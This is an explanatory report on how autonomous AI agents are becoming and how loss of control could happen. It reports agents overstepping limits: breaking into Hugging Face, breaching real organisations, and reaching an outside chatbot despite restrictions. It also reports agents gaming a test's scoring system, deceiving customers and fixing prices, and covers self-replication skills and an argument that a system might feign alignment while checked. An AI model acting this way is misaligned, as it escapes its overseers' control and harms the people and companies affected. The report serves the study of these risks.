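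Stopping an AI system that had spread around the world could cause great harm. In a 2025 paper, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, examined three options: exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and deploying specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue system. The first two would do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect. But Vermeer considered only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. Less harmful local measures might be enough in many cases.

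People would also have to work out what they were fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish who was responsible, because the answer would shape how other countries responded. The exercise suggests that a system could gain time just by being hard to identify, though it isn't evidence of how likely such an attack is.

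### Who keeps the power on?

A system with a secure headquarters would still need electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population. It would consist of AI systems, robots and factories that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

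Cotra's standard is stricter than escaping an owner's control. A purchasing system that secretly drew power from the grid would no longer depend on its owner's consent, but it would still depend on the people who repair the grid. To meet the standard, AI systems would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build data centres to hold them. Intelligence alone would not be enough, because if humanity died out while people still did the physical work at power stations, the AI systems might not be able to build robots before the electricity failed.

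In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans*, Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that AI will stop needing humans within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics for years, gives this less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

Cotra and Lee differ mainly over robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, so better AI could quickly make them useful. Lee doubts that their hands are good enough, and says a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week won't be worth using. He says the delivery robots he saw at a university six years earlier worked well but still aren't everywhere.

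Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems to do this work because it is profitable, and that sufficiently intelligent systems could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee has better evidence about how slowly robots have spread so far. But Cotra's forecast relies on AI becoming much better at learning unfamiliar tasks, and if that happens, the past spread of robots would be a poor guide to the future.

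If AI systems killed everyone before they could maintain themselves, they would destroy themselves too. But this doesn't rule out a takeover, because rulers can depend on the labour of the people they rule. Cotra thinks AI systems could control the world while still relying on humans for essential physical tasks. Lee can imagine an AI running a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do as it tells them. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

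The number of people needed to sustain an AI system therefore matters a good deal. Cotra guesses that today's systems need tens of millions. If a future system needed only a thousand, it might have to bribe or threaten only those people if it were hostile. Lee thinks the number will stay far higher, because a robot that does 99% of a job still needs someone nearby for the remaining 1%, whether at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole. A workforce that large would be difficult to coerce, but it could stop work only if its members knew what they were sustaining and could agree to act.

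An AI system would not need to replace every human worker at once. Power stations need constant attention, but chips can keep working for years, so a system that had secured its electricity might be willing to seize control before working out how to make more chips.

### Losing influence without a rival

Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the world without any AI system attacking them. Governments and markets serve people partly because they need people's work, spending and taxes. As AI takes over the work, that need will shrink, and so will people's ability to make institutions serve them.

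The paper traces this process through the economy, culture and the state. People first lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions. AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch, which influences what they want. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to represent them, and AI gives it new ways to influence them. These changes can reinforce each other. For example, a government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies might favour data centres over households, and citizens who got their news from AI systems might find it harder to organise against the policy.

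This can happen even if no single AI system owns much or pursues goals its operators didn't give it. Kulveit and his co-authors therefore say that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. They think the process could plausibly end in human extinction, since people need a lot of resources to live well.

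In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson disputes the economic part of the argument. He agrees that people will stop earning wages, but says that some will still own capital, which AI systems can invest for them. If AI systems aren't paid, all income will go to human owners. If they are paid, competition from new copies may drive their wages down to subsistence, or governments can tax them. Competition doesn't force owners to give anything away, because a company can let AI run the whole business unsupervised and still keep the profits.

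Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. For everyone to lose it, the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would have to lose it too, and he doubts they would let this happen if truthful AI advisers were warning them. He guesses that universal disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He gives this figure in what he calls very rough notes, written after a couple of days' work.

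This would be little comfort to people who own no capital, since they would lose their influence either way. It also assumes that owners keep control of what they own. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has hardly any say in how the government spends it. But people could see British kings losing power. One was executed and another overthrown, which suggests that powerful people resist when they can see what they are losing.

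Davidson also tried to make the best case for the paper's conclusion and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, companies sell AI systems that flatter their users, and people increasingly prefer systems that play down the long-term risks. Those who want the truth become a shrinking minority, so few people would listen to his truthful advisers even though they would be available.

In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the paper for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Its feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas real societies also resist and change course. He adds that people respond to their beliefs about events, as when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run on a sound bank. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. This is a good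 reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but opposition can fail or come too late.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article on AI liability, replies more simply that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People can do all of this now, but Kulveit and his co-authors ask whether governments will keep responding to voters whose work they no longer need, and holding elections does not settle that.

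Gradual disempowerment is hard to describe as one competitor crossing one threshold. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete directly with autonomous agents. A buyer at the manufacturing company might first lose her job to a colleague who uses the purchasing system well, and the colleague might lose his to the system years later. Neither event would require the system to own anything. If AI systems ever controlled more resources than humans, the buyer might by then have had no say in the company for decades.

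## How much autonomy and how many resources do AI systems have now?

By late 2026, the strongest AI models could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person two working days. Many users had stopped approving their agents' individual steps. Most agents still depended on servers and accounts that people provided, though some had broken into other computers.

Studies measure autonomy in two ways: by the difficulty of the tasks a system can finish without help, and by how much people let it do without asking permission.

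### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the best-known measure of the first kind. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR, the evaluation organisation where Cotra works, pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time.

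The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. A model can therefore fail at tasks much shorter than its horizon and sometimes succeed at longer ones.

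The first five rows below come from estimates that METR (2026) published in January, and the last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
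| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to a fifth. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of roughly 16 hours according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

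METR's estimates of how long a task a model can complete become unreliable even below 16 hours, as the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. David Rein of METR said that the description of the estimate as "extremely noisy" was meant literally. The human completion times for long tasks are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest.

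The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), redid the calculation while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

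Doubling the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, however. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Much of the progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in the easier range. Later gains were above it, so they are more impressive than the same multiples would have been in 2024.

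According to METR, a 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The horizon is therefore not the length of time an agent can work alone, though people often read it that way. It also doesn't measure whether anyone would let the agent try.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. Matching a year of invoices to deliveries is a task of this kind, but much of a buyer's job looks more like deciding whether to drop a supplier who is often late though they helped during the last shortage.

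OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how well agents do the work that the company's researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that models run on.

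By these figures, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work was probably around two or three hours in October. From its own tests, METR had estimated 12 hours for a model released in February. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI estimates times for its own work, which an experienced employee can often do much faster than a newcomer.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. After adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Predictions based on METR's trend are 33 to 41 times higher. He also finds that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

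Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as a description of office work. But an 80% standard is demanding when requests are vague, because a few failures on short tasks are enough to reduce the measured horizon to minutes. The 50% results look different, because an agent that finishes twice as many half-day jobs as it did in the spring is a substantial change for whoever used to do them, even if it can't be trusted to work unsupervised.

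*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Judgement therefore lags behind coding, but it is also improving.

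An AI that could do AI research alone could improve its successors without human direction. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to see how close the company was to building one, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarises their findings. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. But people still ran the research and used the models mainly as assistants. METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

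Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR says it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but other inputs could still explain it.

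The assessment also contributed to some alarming forecasts. Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, though she asked for far more concrete evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people even in her field expected such extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months, and that many of the premises were still strongly disputed.

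### How much people let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the best evidence on autonomy in the second sense, the freedom that people actually give to agents. It covers Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and the service that other businesses use to build Claude into their products.

Anthropic timed each "turn" in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. The increase was smooth and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic infers that people were gradually trusting the agent with bigger jobs, and that existing models could handle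 more autonomy than users gave them.

Turn length is a crude measure of autonomy, as Anthropic admits. A faster model would finish the same job in less time and appear less autonomous. The number of users also doubled in early 2026, and beginners tend to give the agent shorter jobs.

Claude Code normally asks permission before each action, but users can switch this off. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did so in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

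Anthropic plausibly interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but they show only that users were watching on those occasions. They don't measure how often an agent did something that needed stopping while the user wasn't watching.

Agents also limit their own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Users who rely on this are trusting the agent to recognise when it needs help, and Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments.

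Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other businesses had built. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, but that is about 8,000 in the sample. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, where mistakes would be hardest to spot. Involvement probably drops because people don't want to approve several hundred steps.

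Claude itself rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk. Agents involved in moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Most groups scored low for risk whatever their autonomy, and only a few scored high on both. The riskiest group involved planting hidden code to steal access keys and scored 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk. Anthropic believes many of these actions were security tests.

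These ratings come from an Anthropic model judging Anthropic's own customers, and the company could not see whether a person checked the results later. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are relatively easy to undo. The data also predates the strongest models of 2026. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic found that people used the tool for an average of 20 hours a week.

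All of this is evidence of acting without approval. Somebody set the aim each time, even when nobody watched the agent pursue it.

### Computing power, money and a vending machine

AI agents already direct a lot of computing power. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own product. It controls the supply of computing power and can turn it off, but the agents decide, minute by minute, how to use much of that power.

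OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep these agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but it gives a small example of people and AI systems competing for the same budget. The agents were not trying to win that competition, but the researchers were willing to choose them over colleagues.

Agents can also make payments. In April 2025 Mastercard announced Agent Pay, a service that lets an AI agent buy things with a customer's card within limits the customer sets. The money belongs to the customer, who can cancel the agent's permission, so an agent with a card is much like a company's purchasing system.

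Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs gave an agent more freedom in a 2025 experiment called Project Vend. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, while people did the physical work. Claude began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

The agent was good at finding suppliers but ran the shop at a loss. Employees talked it into discounts, and after one of them asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked up on metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. In a second phase, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, the shop had few weeks in which it lost money.

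Andon Labs also runs a simulated version called Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending machine for what would be months of operation. The original 2025 version gave each model $500 and charged it $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but its worst run ended with less than $500. Models sometimes misread a delivery date and never recovered, and one tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

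By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was turning $500 into about $8,000 in a longer version of the simulation. Some of its methods were disreputable. In a variant with competitors, it tried to fix prices. It also promised customers refunds and didn't pay them, which is conflict and not just competition.

The instructions told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It sought resources vigorously because someone asked it to, so the result is weak evidence that AI systems will seek money whatever their goal is. It is better evidence for Hendrycks's worry about markets that reward ruthlessness on an owner's behalf, because an owner who looked only at the balance would have picked this agent over an honest one.

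None of these shops made the AI agent running it self-sufficient. Project Vend's agent depended on people to fill the fridge, and to support itself it would also have had to cover its computing costs from its small takings. The simulation left those costs out of the agent's accounts.

### Could a system copy itself and pay its way?

Autonomous replication, in which an AI system runs new copies of itself without human help, would take the system closer to self-sufficiency. The system would have to obtain money or computing power, acquire its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install them on another computer, and keep the new copy running. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a set of tests called RepliBench (2025) to measure these skills.

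The institute tested these skills separately and in controlled settings, so no model actually spread. The best model in the first study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 when the institute used only the hardest version of each. Models could rent computers from a cloud provider in a simulation and could write simple programs that spread. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial companies require and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

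"Doing well" meant having a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a success rate of just 7% per attempt is enough:

1 − (1 − 0.07)^10 ≈ 0.52

A success rate of one in ten may be enough if a system can try again unnoticed, but it's poor if the first failed identity check alerts a bank.

Success on the institute's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in the two years to 2025. This is fast progress, but completing separate steps is much easier than completing all of them in a row. A system with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. The institute thought a real-world attempt at replication was still unlikely to succeed.

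The tests told the models what to do, so these results show what models can do but not whether they are inclined to do it. A copy on a rented server would not be self-sufficient, because somebody must pay the rent and the cloud company can still switch it off. Models failed at proving an identity and staying in operation, and a system would need to do both to go without human permission for long.

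The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help to write, considered this kind of evidence. It concludes that current systems show early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not enough to make it possible. The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. It also reports that experts disagree widely about how likely this is in the future.

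### The break-ins of 2026

That judgement came five months before the most serious incident so far. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

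METR thought the agents' main motive was to find out how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents acted without approval on a large scale, and they sought resources in the form of information and access to another company's systems. But they did this to do well in a test that people had set, so the attack is weak evidence that they set their own goals. It isn't evidence that they were self-sufficient, because they depended on OpenAI to keep them running.

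A test in July bears on whether many copies of an AI system would work together. Karnofsky's AI systems could email one another but had no obvious common goal. The hundreds of agents taking the July test found one in the test itself. They didn't need to be loyal to other AI systems as long as they believed the same information would help them all.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in tests going back to April. It had set up the tests wrongly, so hacking exercises meant to stay in a practice environment reached the outside world. One model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Some of the models may have mistaken the real organisations for practice targets. If so, the breaches were errors about where the models were allowed to act, and reveal little about the models' goals.

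In September OpenAI said that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. On 20 September, another of its agents consulted an outside chatbot during training, although its internet access was supposed to be restricted. The agent obtained a resource, outside help, without permission, presumably to get on with its task. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, or about one for every six runs, although a single run could include several.

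A sceptic can explain most of this without treating the models as rivals. The companies trained models to be good at hacking, rewarded them for high scores, gave them hacking tasks and failed to contain them. When a factory robot swings through a gap in its safety cage, we blame whoever left the gap. Goertzel's remark that the models were only trying to complete their goals fits this explanation. So does the fact that around 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack on Hugging Face, though some may never have learned of it. If intelligence almost always led to power-seeking, one might expect more agents to have joined.

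The sceptic is probably right about the motives, since no incident described here shows a system pursuing a final aim of its own. The companies could also stop the agents once they knew what was happening. But the instrumental argument doesn't depend on a system having its own final aim, and the Hugging Face agents behaved much as the argument would lead us to expect when they went after things that were off limits in order to understand a marking scheme. They did this on a real company's computers, whereas laboratories test self-preservation with invented dilemmas.

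The comparison with a robot also fails because the agents' actions were harder to detect. An engineer can see a robot arm come through its cage. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. During that week, the people who could have switched the agents off did not know they had a reason to.

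## Is there a point at which a system becomes autonomous, and does the risk jump there?

A Claude Code user can make the agent more autonomous in a second by switching off permission requests, without changing the model. The purchasing system becomes more autonomous gradually, as the manufacturing company relaxes its approval rules. The point at which people start calling such a system autonomous matters for safety only if harm becomes much more likely, or much worse, beyond it.

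### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role. To keep everything else fixed, they imagine one agent that can browse the web and write code and documents. At every level, the user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

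| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work in parallel. The user can edit the agent's work or take over any task. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice. The user can pause it and request changes. |
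| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only if it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off switch. |

The agent is equally capable in every row, which is why Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision. They also distinguish autonomy from agency. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and it depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that does sums all day without supervision, and can use only a calculator, has a lot of autonomy but very little agency, and hardly anyone would be afraid of it.

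Real arrangements don't always fit the scale. Experienced Claude Code users often stop requiring approval for actions but interrupt whenever they like, which puts them somewhere between approver and observer. The "user" can also be another AI system, so an agent at level 1 might take every instruction from a machine, with no human involved.

Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates, and to recertify it when its tools or surroundings change. A tester would first run the agent without help. If it completed enough tasks, it would count as level 5. If not, the tester would give approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeded. Their definition of autonomy leaves out capability, but this test measures how much help an agent needs rather than how much freedom its owner gives it. A better model would therefore score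 higher even if its owner still insisted on approving everything.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale with a different top level, classifying agents by what the model controls inside the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, picks tools, and decides whether to keep going. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code, and the paper calls only these agents fully autonomous.

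The two scales can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders. A coding agent that writes its own programs and runs each one only with its user's approval could be at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but at most at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. A purchasing system that spends millions unsupervised, but only through a fixed ordering tool, could be at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale and below the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale.

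### Who watches the road?

Carmakers have worked with such thresholds for years. SAE International, an engineering association, publishes a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals.

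Between levels 2 and 3, the duty to watch the road passes from the driver to the car. In principle, a manufacturer could sell two cars with the same sensors and software, one at each level, and their drivers would behave differently. At 130 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs ten seconds to put down her phone and make sense of the traffic will travel about 360 metres before she can take over.

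Autonomy can also change who is responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and makes a company responsible instead.

Whether the change makes the road more dangerous depends on how well the driver was watching before. The car has lost a real safeguard if she was alert, but very little if she was half asleep because the car left her with nothing to do. In the second case, the manufacturer also can no longer blame her for crashes.

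In its directive on autonomy in weapons, the US Department of Defense defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A missile that homes in on a tank an operator picked is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches a valley and picks the tank itself is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can call it off. Mitchell and colleagues describe autonomous weapons as ones that can attack "without meaningful human control", which might exclude the supervised drone.

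The manufacturing company would cross a line of this kind if it told its buyer that she no longer had to check orders, even if the software stayed the same. She would previously have had a chance to notice a misplaced decimal point in a supplier's price list, but now nobody would. If the error led the software to order ten times too much steel, the company would also have to argue with the supplier and the software developer over who was to blame, since it could hardly blame her.

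People choose where to draw these lines and could draw them in several places. Crossing one changes who has to monitor the machine and who is responsible for it.

### Hourly and daily checks

Suppose the purchasing system takes 100 actions an hour, day and night, and one action in 10,000 does harm. The expected number of harmful actions between reviews is 0.01 if someone reviews its work every hour and 0.24 if someone reviews it once a day.

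The reviews shorten the time before somebody corrects each harmful act, but they don't reduce the number of harmful acts, which averages 0.24 a day on either schedule. Suppose a mistaken order costs the company $1,000 an hour until someone cancels it. On average, that takes half the interval between reviews. The table compares the average cost of such a mistake with that of an irreversible one, such as a payment to a fraudster, which costs $50,000 at once.

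| Review | Expected harmful acts since last review | Daily cost if someone can correct the mistake | Daily cost if nobody can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 0.01 | $120 | $12,000 |
| Every day | 0.24 | $2,880 | $12,000 |
| Every week | 1.68 | $20,160 | $12,000 |

For mistakes that someone can correct, the company's losses grow in proportion to the time between its checks on the system, and there is no interval at which the system suddenly becomes dangerous.

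### Where the slope becomes a step

The last column is the same in every row because a later review can't recover money that is permanently lost. Only a check beforehand helps. If the buyer approved every action in advance and caught nine in ten of the harmful ones, the expected daily cost would fall from $12,000 to $1,200. Removing her approval would then raise it tenfold, so in this case the risk does jump when the system starts to act without permission.

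The size of the jump depends on what share of harmful actions she catches. If she caught only one in twenty, the daily cost with her approval would be $11,400, and dropping the approval requirement would make almost no difference.

A company could require approval only for irreversible actions. If 0.8% of the purchasing system's actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, the buyer would have to make a decision about once every 75 minutes. However, the irreversible actions would first have to be identified, and Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may have trouble telling which of its actions are consequential.

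Danger can also jump when harm grows faster than people can respond. Suppose a program starts copying itself onto other computers, the number of copies doubles every hour, and a security team can shut down at most 1,000 at once. If the team checks every eight hours, it will find no more than 256 copies and can remove them all, but if it checks once a day, it may find about 17 million. The team has about ten hours before there are too many copies to shut down at once. If the number doubled once a day instead, the team would have about ten days.

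In this example, the jump in risk depends on the program's speed and the team's capacity, regardless of the program's assigned level of autonomy. The team also has to recognise what is happening before it can respond, which OpenAI was slow to do in July.

These calculations treat harm as an accident, but a misaligned system might behave perfectly while people were checking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that it would be rational for a system weaker than humans to pretend to share their aims until it could achieve its own, as plotters do before a coup.

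The system's abilities might have grown smoothly in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues think there may be no definite moment when AI matches people's general abilities, but instead "a steady increase in risks" as skills such as hacking and persuasion improve. The jump in risk would then come from a change in what the system expected it could do without being stopped or punished. Ending the need for approval might cause that change, but so might a stolen password or a larger budget.

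### Arguments for a limit on autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop short of the top level of their scale. They wrote their paper at Hugging Face, about a year and a half before OpenAI's agents attacked the company. They collected descriptions of agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, then examined how giving up human control affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level, while others grow as people give up control. For example, an agent that takes many steps can build on its own early mistake.

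Their best argument for a line at the top level concerns security. At the lower levels, developers decide which code an agent can run, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for instance. An agent that writes its own code might get around the block in a way nobody foresaw. This difference is real, because a developer can check a fixed list of permitted actions but not every program an agent might write. The developer can still run the agent's code on an isolated computer, although the break-ins of 2026 showed that isolation can fail.

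Mitchell and colleagues say they find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. Their method can't support that conclusion so firmly, because it sorts possible benefits and harms without measuring how often agents at each level of autonomy hurt anyone. Their own list also includes benefits that grow with autonomy, such as sparing users from guiding every step. Their position is more persuasive as a claim about the burden of proof. If a system that keeps some human control can do nearly as much good, whoever wants to remove that control should have to explain what full autonomy would add.

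Mitchell and colleagues discuss some arguments for full autonomy. Supporters say that autonomous machines could make up for human error and irrationality, and that artificial general intelligence, which some people think would have to be fully autonomous, could help to end hunger or climate change. Feng and colleagues give narrower examples, such as material so complicated that a user's interventions would only add mistakes, or an agent working in a sealed simulation where its actions can't affect anyone.

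Speed is another reason to let a system act without human approval. Automatic emergency braking, for example, has to start before the driver could respond to a request for permission. But the brakes do one thing, under conditions that engineers can test in advance, so their safety record would be a poor argument for letting an agent with a company's bank details act at its own discretion.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, in an opinion piece for Gulf Times, argues that it matters greatly whether an AI system advises a person or makes the final decision. In his example, one company buys a part from another. The part costs the seller $60 to make and is worth $100 to the buyer, so both gain from any price in between. If the buyer's system will never pay more than $61, and the seller has no other customer, the seller has to accept a profit of $1. If the seller then gets a system that will never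 take less than $99, there is no sale, and the companies lose the $40 gain they could have shared.

A person given the same stubborn advice could still give way, and Acemoglu thinks most people would, because they care about their reputation and lack the nerve to take every dispute to the brink. He compares a world of autonomous bargaining systems to a game of chicken in which neither driver can swerve. On this argument, moving from adviser to agent makes a real difference, because an extreme demand is much more convincing when nobody can soften it. But the harm also depends on how companies train their systems. Companies could train them to compromise, and would have good reason to if their systems kept losing sales.

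### Intelligence without goals

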